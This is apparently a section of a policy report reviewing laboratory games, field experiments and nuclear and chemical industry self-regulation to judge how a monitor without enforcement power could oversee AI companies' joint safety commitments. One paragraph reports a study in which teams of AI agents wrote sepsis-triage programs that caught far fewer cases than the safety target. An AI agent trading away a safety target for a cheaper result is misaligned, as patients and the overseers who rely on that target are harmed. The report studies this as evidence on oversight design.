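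Disapproval worked less well when players changed groups every round. Contributions in those sessions averaged only 5.0 tokens while players could express disapproval. Companies that make a joint commitment deal with the same few rivals for years, so the results from fixed groups are probably a better guide.

Disapproval also had to come from more than one player before its target tended to contribute more. With fines, players who received even a single point tended to contribute more in the next round, but with disapproval they did so on average only after receiving more than 15 of the 30 possible points, which had to come from at least two of the other three members. Masclet and colleagues caution that something else may have caused these increases. If the pattern is real, a monitor's criticism may achieve little unless the other members join in. In the four-company example, a report that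 nobody at one company is reviewing alarms would carry more weight if the other three publicly agreed that this broke the promise.

Disapproval had the clear advantage of being free. Every group that used it earned more in the first five rounds than in comparable rounds without points, while only half the groups with fines did. By the last five rounds, average earnings were similar under both systems, because the cost of fining offset the higher contributions. This advantage matters less for a safety commitment, since the public cares about the precautions members take and not about what they earn.

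### Names and faces

Andreoni and Petrie (2004), in *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, tested whether it matters that players know who gave what. They recruited 200 students in Wisconsin to play a game in groups of five. A token was worth two cents to a player who kept it, or one cent to each of the five members if the player contributed it. Each student played eight rounds with each of five groups. The screen showed the group's total alone, each member's contribution, photographs of the members, or each photograph with that member's contribution below it.

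| What players saw besides the total | Average share contributed | Share of decisions to give nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 30% | 40% |
| Individual contributions | 27% | 46% |
| Photographs | 40% | 22% |
| Photographs with contributions | 48% | 22% |

Showing people's contributions or their photographs alone made no statistically significant difference, but showing both raised giving by 59%. This is the strongest laboratory evidence here that visibility can work without penalties. The null result for showing contributions anonymously agrees with the extra sessions in Zurich.

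The effect faded, however. With photographs and contributions on screen, players gave 55% of their tokens in the first round with a group and 27% in the eighth. By then, the result was no longer distinguishable from the one with photographs alone. It was still higher than the 18% given in the last round when players saw only the total, but only 20 students played that version, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

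Showing contributions without names may even have encouraged free-riding. Andreoni and Petrie called players laggards if they gave five tokens or fewer in the first round with at least four of their five groups. Laggards made up 38% of players who saw anonymous contributions and 5% of those who saw contributions with photographs. In the anonymous version, most groups contained more laggards than generous players, and the remaining players in those groups gave little. A monitor of AI companies that reported "one member is not reviewing its alarms" would similarly be describing behaviour without identifying the company. Members that use their redaction rights to remove company names from a report may be removing the part that would have changed behaviour.

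In another version of the game, the screen showed photographs but reported only whether each player had given 0–14 tokens or 15–20. The share of contributions in the upper band rose from 38% to 56%, but many players gave exactly 15, the minimum for that band, and average giving barely changed. A monitor that reports only whether members have passed or failed should expect them to do just enough to pass, so it matters a lot where it sets the pass mark.

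In the other version, players chose whether to give publicly or anonymously. They gave 56% of their tokens, compared with 48% when publication was automatic, though this difference could be due to chance. Almost nobody used the anonymous option, and one player explained that the others would assume anyone who did had given nothing. A company that declines to publish a monitor's findings might face the same suspicion if its rivals publish theirs.

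### Talk

A monitor without enforcement power can also bring the members together to discuss what they are doing. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner 1991; final version 1992) used common-pool games to compare talk alone, penalties alone and the two combined. Unlike the students in Zurich, its players stayed in the same groups, did not know when the game would end and could develop individual reputations.

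Talking helped a great deal, even though nothing bound the players to what they said. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman et al., 2014) reports that, without talk, players in two versions of the game drifted towards the overuse that theory predicts for selfish people. When players could talk before every round, groups whose members each had 10 units of effort to spend quickly reached almost 100% of the best possible return from the resource. Groups whose members each had 25 units reached only about 60%. Someone with 25 units can take more by breaking an agreement, so the difference fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper commitments are harder to keep without enforcement.

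Penalties without talk were much less successful. Players paid to fine those who took too much, but they fined so heavily that the fines and fees cost more than the group gained from taking less. Groups that first agreed on a plan, then adopted fines to protect it, did far better. The discussion gave everyone a shared idea of what counted as a breach, so they needed few fines.

These experiments did not test visibility alone, so they can't show what a silent observer would have achieved. They do suggest that a monitor could help by getting members to agree on exactly what they have promised. Members would have to keep talking, though. Players who could speak before every round had a chance to renew their agreement each time, whereas companies often make a joint promise at a single summit and don't continue the discussion afterwards.

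### A safety lead among AI agents

A recent experiment with AI agents is closer to evidence for enforcement power than for monitoring alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams of nine agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The budget was too small to meet the safety target, so the agents had to choose between saving money and catching cases. With three of the five models, a team's program caught far fewer cases than a single agent's, with a gap of up to 59 percentage points. Naming one agent as safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average across the models. But this lead could change any file in the project, a power comparable to a monitor being able to rewrite a member company's software. Requiring agents to escalate concerns to the team's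 manager didn't reliably help, and neither did reviewers who could send a colleague's work back until they approved it. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead who could only advise, so they could not separate the effect of the power to make changes from the effect of having one agent responsible for checking the whole system. In a second task, recommending news articles, a safety lead alone made almost no difference. The agents also shared a goal and had no reason to hide anything from the lead. The result may help a company decide who should be responsible for safety among its own staff or AI agents, but it is weak evidence about rival companies or states.

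### From students to companies

The stakes in these games were tiny. At Purdue, a player gave up 40 cents a round by contributing everything instead of nothing. People may well give up 40 cents to avoid disapproval from three strangers, but a company that delays a model by three months could lose a large part of its market. However, disapproval in the laboratory had no further consequences, whereas a company that breaks a public promise might lose customers or staff. The experiments don't measure either effect.

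Players also had little chance to refuse observation. Andreoni and Petrie let them give anonymously in one version, but otherwise they couldn't hide a contribution, delay its publication or leave for a group with less scrutiny, and the computer reported every number correctly. Of the four steps from a hidden problem to a repaired one, the experimenters generally fixed access, detection and reporting at 100% and studied how people responded. A monitor that finds and reports 38% of problems would give members much less reason to worry about disapproval or fines. It would also have to persuade others that it was right, because whether a company left an alarm unreviewed is easier to dispute than whether a student contributed three tokens.

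The games also had no separate monitor. The players watched one another, and each had a direct interest in how the others behaved. This may matter, because the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work reports that monitoring in her field studies worked better when insiders did it than when outsiders did. An outside group watching four AI companies might therefore have less influence than the companies would have on each other, although the companies would be even more reluctant to open their systems to each other than to outsiders.

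## Field experiments: auditors, observers and inspectors assigned at random

Unlike players in the laboratory, politicians, road builders and factory owners can hide what they do, move it elsewhere or pay someone to misreport it. Researchers have tested monitors on them by randomly choosing which places get a monitor or a better one. If enough places take part, the two groups should be alike in other ways, so a difference in how people behave is probably due to the monitor.

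The monitors in these experiments had very different enforcement power behind them. Election observers could only watch and report, while pollution inspectors worked for an agency that could have a factory's electricity cut off.

### Election observers

Election observers resemble the monitor in the four-company example. They may enter a polling station, take notes and publish a report, but they cannot stop the voting or correct the count.

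Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, measured how observers affected the vote in Armenia's 2003 presidential election. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, an intergovernmental body, gave each of its observer teams a list of polling stations to visit. The staff who wrote the lists wanted to cover the whole country without overlap and knew little about how each station was likely to vote, so Hyde treated the choice of stations as nearly random. Robert Kocharian, the incumbent president, whose government sponsored most of the fraud, averaged 54% of the vote at stations observers did not visit and 48% at those they did.

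Observers reached 70% of polling stations in the capital but only 26% in one province. This uneven coverage doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gap fell only from 5.9 points to 5.5 after adjusting for urban stations and for those near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory Kocharian came from.

The effect lasted into the runoff two weeks later, when Kocharian did about 4 points worse at stations that observers had visited in the first round. Kocharian won, but Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Hyde's conclusion that the observers may have caused the runoff, since he had missed a first-round majority by only about half a percentage point.

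A lower vote for the incumbent does not necessarily mean less fraud. *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* points out that the observers' presence could have affected the vote indirectly. Indonesia's 2004 presidential runoff, where Hyde helped assign observers at random, provides some support for this. Few people expected fraud on polling day, yet the incumbent did better where observers went, perhaps because officials followed the rules more closely. In Armenia, however, observers recorded significant irregularities at more than 10% of the stations they visited, so deterrence is the more likely explanation there.

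### Fraud that moves

A party that sees an observer at one polling station can cheat at the next one. Suppose party workers respond to an observer by moving ten false votes to a neighbouring station. The gap between the two stations grows by 20 votes, so the observer appears very effective, but total fraud is unchanged. Hyde's comparison could not rule this out, although the Armenian observers made such shifting harder by not announcing their visits.

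Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, designed an experiment to detect such displacement during voter registration before Ghana's 2008 elections. Officials had expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Some of the excess came from people who registered again after losing a card, but the two main parties also accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally. A party that plans to stuff ballot boxes needs extra names on the register, because otherwise turnout will look suspiciously high.

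Ichino and Schündeln randomly chose 13 constituencies to have observers and 26 to have none. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the local areas for visits. They could then compare unobserved areas near an observer with areas in constituencies that had no observers. The observers arrived unannounced, stayed for an hour or two on the first visit, and were not allowed to interfere.

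Registration grew by about 26% on average between 2004 and 2008. The table shows the estimated difference in growth compared with areas in constituencies without observers.

| Local area in a constituency with observers | Difference in growth, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Observed, no other observed area within 5 km | −7.6 |
| Observed, one other observed area within 5 km | −5.9 |
| Unobserved, no observed area within 5 km | −4.1 |
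| Unobserved, one observed area within 5 km | −1.4 |

Even in unobserved areas, registration grew 4.1 points less if the constituency had observers elsewhere, perhaps because party workers thought observers were watching the whole constituency. This estimate is uncertain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The evidence for displacement is stronger. Each observed area within 5 km added about 2.7 points to an unobserved area's growth. By these estimates, registration in an unobserved area with two observed neighbours would grow 1.3 points more than if its constituency had no observers.

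Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers still prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, after subtracting those that moved. Stricter officials probably do not explain the reduction, because a later survey found that about 60% of officials in observed areas had asked for identification, compared with 56% elsewhere.

Little happened after the observers reported what they saw. They sent checklists to the coalition of civic groups that had recruited them, and the coalition issued one public statement during registration and another at the end. False registration was punishable by up to a year in prison, but the authorities almost never prosecuted anyone. The parties seem to have avoided observers mainly because they wanted to appear to win fairly.

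*Election Observers and Electoral Fraud* reports that at Ghana's next general election, more than 1,000 randomly assigned observers cut by about 60% the chance that a station recorded more votes than it had registered voters. According to *Electoral fraud or violence*, the parties' response depended on local competition. Where one party dominated, it used its local network to move fraud to unobserved stations. In competitive areas, activists moved violence to those stations instead, because this took less organisation.

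*Election observer effects*, by contrast, reports that 768 randomly assigned observers in 21 cities had only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote in Russia's 2011 parliamentary election. One possible reason is that the ruling party expected little reaction to the observers' reports and so had less to fear from exposure.

If a monitor reads the logs of one research team, an AI company could also move its riskiest experiments to another team. Choosing teams at random and without notice makes this harder, but the monitor would also have to compare the company's total activity before and after its visits to find out whether the work had moved.

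### Auditors and villagers

The Nobel Prize's summary of Ostrom's field studies favoured insiders over outsiders as monitors. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested both in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a road with government money. To work out how much money went missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. On average, about 24% of the spending villages reported was unaccounted for.

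The national audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken told officials in randomly chosen villages, before they bought any materials, that auditors would certainly come. This reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points.

To strengthen villagers' oversight, Olken sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, and the answers were summarised at the meetings. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned hundreds of comments in each village. They discussed corruption more openly, but missing spending fell only slightly, and the fall could have been due to chance.

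The invitations did substantially reduce missing wages, but they had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up three quarters of spending. Workers notice when their pay disappears and have a personal reason to complain. Missing gravel is harder to see, and each villager can leave the objecting to others. Olken suggests that this free-riding explains why community oversight achieved so little overall.

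The comment forms reduced missing spending in some cases, but only when schools handed them out. When village officials helped distribute the forms, the officials could give them to their own supporters. A monitor of an AI company faces a similar problem if the company chooses which employees the monitor may interview.

Nearly 20% of spending remained unaccounted for even where officials knew their project would be audited. Most of the auditors' findings were procedural and would not have proved theft in court. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which suggests they replaced one form of corruption with another that auditors were less likely to question.

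The auditors worked for the government, so their findings could in theory lead to prosecution, but rarely did. They also read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials who had stolen money sometimes had to return it in public. Olken thinks this public exposure mattered more than the remote threat of prosecution. That is plausible, but all the audited villages faced both, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

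### Who pays the auditor

An outside auditor is of little use if it reports whatever the client wants. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measures the factory's pollution on three visits and reports to the state's pollution control board. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee, much as AI developers usually do with outside evaluators.

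Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors therefore could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues measured how much the auditors misreported by hiring independent engineers to test the same pollutants at the same places soon afterwards. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors also reported 73% of their readings as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the law.

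The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system, and the others received a package of four changes.

| Part of the audit | Usual system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a fee that it negotiated | A central fund paid a fee fixed in advance, 45,000 rupees at first |
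| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated 20% of readings, chosen at random, without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

Under the reformed system, the share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell from about 29% to 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

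Every factory in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of changing who pays the auditor, although people often cite it as evidence that the client should not pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without the repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being lenient.

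The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. They resemble Tirole's rewards for bad news, except that an auditor could also earn them by correctly reporting that a factory was clean. Auditors under the usual system also became more accurate when engineers had recently checked one of their clients, so the checks probably helped too.

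More honest audits led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of this gap, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the pollution board. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the legal limit, the board imposed its harshest measures over 70% of the time: a closure warning or a cut in electricity or water. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Factories only slightly over the limit seem to have stayed there, as the share of readings within the law rose by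 less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The reform made reports much more accurate for factories in general, but factories cut pollution mainly where an accurate report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

### Twice as many inspections

The pollution board also sent its own inspectors. In a second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to double the rate of inspection at factories chosen at random instead of those that officials suspected. The penalties stayed the same. The sample contained 960 factories, according to J-PAL's summary of the paper.

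Judging the programme by its activity would have overstated its success. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that factories in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the board was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, and compliance rose only slightly.

This seems to be because the board's officials already knew roughly where to look. When they chose which factories to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and might make ten visits to those they expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues used the results to model the board's decisions, and estimated that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Most of the extra random visits went to factories with few violations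 that the board would punish severely.

Random visits are still useful. Officials' information about pollution was poor, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A monitor that visits only the places it suspects will miss problems elsewhere, and members may learn which places it ignores. A monitor of AI companies would probably do best to make most of its visits where it expects serious problems and some at random to test those expectations.

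The two Gujarat experiments ran at the same time under the same pollution board, so they can be roughly compared, although their samples differed and auditors and inspectors do different jobs. Making auditors honest reduced pollution noticeably, while doubling the number of inspections achieved little. This suggests that counts of the inspections a monitor carried out, or of the minor breaches it recorded, are poor evidence of whether members have become safer.

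### Communities that monitor themselves

Villagers in Indonesia did little to protect road materials, but other communities have monitored shared resources more successfully. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports on coordinated trials in six countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The researchers introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities, and most adopted it. On average, people used somewhat less of the shared resource. A brief on the trials by EGAP, a research network, reports that they also knew more about managing the resource and were more satisfied with it.

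Communities differed widely in whether they did any monitoring, which these averages don't show. In a trial in the Brazilian state of Ceará, researchers encouraged 80 communities to monitor their groundwater, but few did. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* links this to the difficulty of organising the work and to physical barriers. Groundwater is also hard to measure, whereas anyone can see that a tree has been cut down.

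Two similar trials in Uganda had conflicting results. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson 2007, final version 2009) reports on a trial in 50 rural health centres. People living near randomly chosen centres received information about the quality of care and met staff to agree on improvements. A year later, these centres had 16% more outpatient visits, infants weighed more, and child deaths were 1.7 percentage points lower. Residents had also become more involved in monitoring the staff. The trial seemed to be strong evidence that giving people information could improve a public service even if they had no formal power over its staff.

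*The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2019) reports on a much larger trial, closely modelled on that one, with 376 health centres and more than 14,000 households. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but a later version of the paper, *Can Citizen Pressure be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, reports no effect on how often people used the clinics or on child mortality. Residents also did not monitor or sanction health workers more than before.

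Chance may explain part of the difference. Results from 50 centres vary more than results from 376, and a small trial that happens to find a large effect is more likely to become famous. The larger trial therefore deserves more weight, though it does not show that the first result was wrong.

Child mortality in Uganda had also fallen steeply in the decade between the two trials, so a clinic that improved its care in the later one had fewer deaths left to prevent. Raffler and colleagues stress that the success of citizen pressure depends on how good health conditions are to begin with.

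In the larger trial, staff improved slightly even though residents did not put more pressure on them. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that took part, attributes this to information combined with increased oversight. Staff may have worked harder simply because outsiders were paying attention. If so, the effect came from the kind of attention that a monitor without enforcement power provides, but it was small.

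The community trials are reasonably consistent with the idea that people monitor effectively when they can see a problem, suffer from it personally and can do something about it. Users of a shared forest meet all three conditions, since they can cut more themselves if others don't hold back. Indonesian workers met them when monitoring their own wages. Ugandan patients could often see that a nurse was absent, but could do little to make the nurse come to work. This explanation comes from comparing different places after the fact, and no trial has tested it directly. If it is right, members of a joint AI commitment who can see inside each other's companies should monitor each other fairly well, while the public would need help with both seeing problems and responding to them.

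### What happened to those caught

Most of the monitors in these experiments had at least a distant penalty behind them.

| Experiment | Effect on behaviour | Consequence that wrongdoers could face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observers in Armenia | Incumbent's vote about 6 points lower | Mostly public and foreign criticism |
| Observers in Ghana, 2008 | Fewer new registrations, with some displacement | Public criticism; prosecution almost never happened |
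| Audits in Indonesia | Missing spending 8 points lower | Public exposure, repayment and, rarely, prosecution |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Pollution lower, mainly at the dirtiest factories | Citations, closure and loss of electricity or water |
| Extra inspections in Gujarat | Slightly better compliance | The same penalties |
| Larger health trial in Uganda | Slightly better treatment | Pressure from patients, which did not increase |

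Only the Indonesian and Gujarat studies had independent measurements of what a monitor should have found, so they provide the best evidence on detection. They suggest that the number of visits matters less than monitors' incentives and where they look. Gujarat's auditors concealed violations they could easily have measured, and largely stopped when somebody checked their work and paid them for accuracy. Indonesian auditors visited every village they had promised to and still rarely found proof of theft.

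The evidence on correction is less direct, because none of the experiments followed individual problems from a monitor's report to their repair. The researchers measured how much wrongdoing took place when people expected a monitor, which combines the effects of repair and deterrence. The results from Armenia and Ghana suggest that observers who can only report deter some cheating, so the 19% correction rate in the earlier worked example probably understates what such a monitor can achieve. But it is easier to deter a party from adding false names to a register than to persuade it to remove names already there. Similarly, an AI company may find it easier to avoid a new violation than to withdraw a product it has already released.

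The clearest evidence that monitored parties correct their violations comes from Gujarat, where factories that were already polluting heavily reduced their emissions under threat of closure. No field experiment has kept the monitor the same and varied only the penalty, as Fehr and Gächter did with students in Zurich, so it is unclear how much those factories would have reduced their emissions if the honest auditors had reported to an agency that could only publish the results.

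## Case histories of industries that monitor themselves

Researchers can sometimes use an industry's own records to follow a problem from a monitor's report to its repair, which the field experiments don't allow. After major accidents, companies in nuclear power, chemicals and clothing made joint safety commitments. In some of these industries, companies sent inspectors to one another's plants, while in others they at first assessed themselves.

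### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO has no legal authority over its members. That authority belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can fine them or shut them down.

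At the time of GAO's review, INPO inspected each plant about every 17 months and judged it against standards higher than the law required. Its teams, which included staff from other utilities, presented their findings privately to the owner's chief executive. INPO also placed each plant in a numbered category, with 5 being the worst. It now also monitors plants between visits. American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how INPO collects data on equipment, power output and incidents, and writes up an "area for improvement" when it sees a large enough gap.

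Much of INPO's influence comes from executives' embarrassment in front of their peers. Chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations of their plants, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of INPO, Rees found its self-regulation surprisingly successful. As the title suggests, an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them, so every utility has a reason to want the others' weaknesses fixed. This may be why INPO could be harsh with its members even though their own executives sat on its board.

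Insurance adds financial pressure. GAO found that INPO sent its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers property damage and the cost of replacement power. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that federal law makes the utilities share the cost of each other's accidents.

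NRC inspectors stationed at the plants had to read INPO's reports, but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO's officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make staff less candid and encourage utilities to aim for the legal minimum. But confidentiality also meant that the public learned less. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case concerned relief valves that staff at three plants had set wrongly. In 1982 the NRC had also cut back one type of team inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

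### Peach Bottom

The case of Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, shows how INPO dealt with a member that resisted it. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a confidential history of the case for the board of the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president, Austin, forwarded it to the NRC with his own letter (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO found clear evidence that performance was declining. It told the company's top two executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, partly because they expected headquarters to overrule them. Inspectors returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant the lowest rating. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, the inspectors listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low".

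The executives responded defensively, so INPO tried other forms of persuasion. Pate sent a special letter, and a small team checked on progress in April 1986. Pate also met the top two executives privately after operators mishandled the control rods that regulate a reactor's power. INPO had warned the whole industry about such errors in 1983. The plant's training coordinator had later added an INPO report on the subject to the operators' reading list, but another manager removed it.

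By October 1986 the plant had improved enough to move up one category, but INPO still listed 23 findings, compared with 25 in 1985 and 26 in 1984. Some may have been new problems that replaced repaired ones, though INPO noted that many were long-standing.

Mild enforcement did not solve the problem either. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and that November the commission's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive.

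Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and improve their conduct. The engineers told managers about serious misconduct and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's own investigation later heard allegations that almost every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point.

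Pate's history does not mention INPO reporting sleeping operators before the shutdown. INPO had detected the weak supervision that allowed the misconduct, but apparently not the worst of the misconduct.

The shutdown removed the immediate danger, but management was slower to change. The company blamed the plant's staff and submitted a recovery plan that included psychological assessments for operators. On 28 August Pate told a committee of the board that the real problem was at headquarters and that the plan would probably not produce lasting change. In mid-September the company's executives were still telling the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, publicly rebuked them and said the plant would not restart anytime soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Less than four weeks later the company announced a reorganisation of its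 headquarters.

INPO thought little of the reorganisation, because it mostly moved the same managers into new positions. INPO's September inspection had put the plant back in the lowest category. When INPO presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked why he was being told about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December the company also refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation. After Pate insisted, it allowed one INPO manager to read them at headquarters. The interviews contained worse allegations than the company had disclosed to INPO, including that a whole control-room crew had been asleep at once and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights on duty.

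In his January letter, Pate told the board that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable and that the company needed enough outsiders to change its culture. He asked the board to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. He also advised against some of the extra monitoring the company had planned, because he thought that too many independent reviewers would undermine the managers responsible for the plant and that resentment of the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. However, those engineers had exposed what INPO's inspections missed.

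By the end of January, Austin reported that the company had hired 29 people from outside, 12 of them as managers or supervisors. It had also appointed a new plant manager, formed new operating teams and begun looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear work. Austin promised that the company would address all of INPO's findings. Zech (1988) explained that the NRC would decide which corrections the company had to make before restarting the plant.

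INPO had warned the company for 27 months before the shutdown, but the company did not fix the underlying problems. It made its largest changes in the ten months after the shutdown, when it could not earn money from the plant until it satisfied the NRC. INPO's advice was far more effective once ignoring it meant losing money. INPO still contributed a great deal, because it had identified the failures at headquarters years earlier and kept the company from blaming only the operators.

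Enforcement power does not guarantee quick repairs if the regulator is reluctant to use it. In 1979 the NRC recommended that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio add another pump to the system that feeds water to its steam generators. It then gave the owner time to study alternatives, and GAO reports that the system failed before the pump was installed.

### The world association before and after Fukushima

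Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Membership is voluntary but carries obligations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. Like INPO, WANO sends teams of experienced operators to review other members' plants. But its members are in many countries, so no single regulator backs its findings.

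In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A month later Laurent Stricker, chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), admitted that the industry had been overconfident. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) reports that WANO had used the lessons of earlier disasters to improve how operators ran reactors, but not how companies designed them. Safety reviews also often assumed that only one reactor at a site would have an accident. Stronger enforcement powers would not have helped with design problems that WANO's reviewers had not been asked to find.

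WANO's members unanimously approved reforms that October. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) lists the reforms as reviews every four years with follow-up visits in between, a wider remit that included design upgrades, and sanctions for members that did not comply. The members apparently no longer thought persuasion was enough. WANO's reviews were still much less frequent than INPO's, which took place every 24 months in 2011, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

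World Nuclear News' *WANO reports on post-Fukushima improvements* describes 12 reform projects that WANO later completed, on subjects including severe accidents, emergency support and the frequency of reviews. This shows that the members changed their monitor, but it doesn't show how often plants fixed the problems the monitor found.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry began with much weaker monitoring. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against chemical companies in general. In 1989 the industry's trade association, which had about 180 members, created Responsible Care, a program that required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

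The codes required companies to have programmes for reducing waste but did not set the amount they had to cut. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. A member of its board described this approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared this total with an estimate of what a plant of that size and type would normally release. They then averaged the results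 for each company's plants and tracked the averages from year to year.

Responsible Care members already polluted more than non-members of similar size and production type, and they improved more slowly once the programme had started. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care sped up improvement, and weak evidence that members fell behind.

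One possible explanation is that companies joined for protection from criticism and then had less reason to improve. Another is that members measured their emissions more carefully and so reported higher emissions.

Membership did seem to protect companies' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others after the programme began. If the programme reassured the public without members cutting pollution any faster, it weakened one of the pressures that might have made them do so.

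The evidence on accidents is more favourable. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. To allow for differences between companies that joined and those that did not, they used the pressure that pollution regulators put on each company. They assumed that this pressure made companies more likely to join but did not directly affect accidents. If it also prevented accidents in other ways, for instance by leading companies to replace old equipment, the estimate would overstate the programme's effect. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

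Even the smaller estimate suggests that a programme without penalties can prevent some accidents. Companies already have a strong interest in preventing explosions, which destroy their equipment and stop production, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument about promises that members would mostly keep anyway.

The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005, which let researchers test the effect of adding independent checks. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others between 1996 and 2010, in a sample of 821, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents in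 a sample of 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

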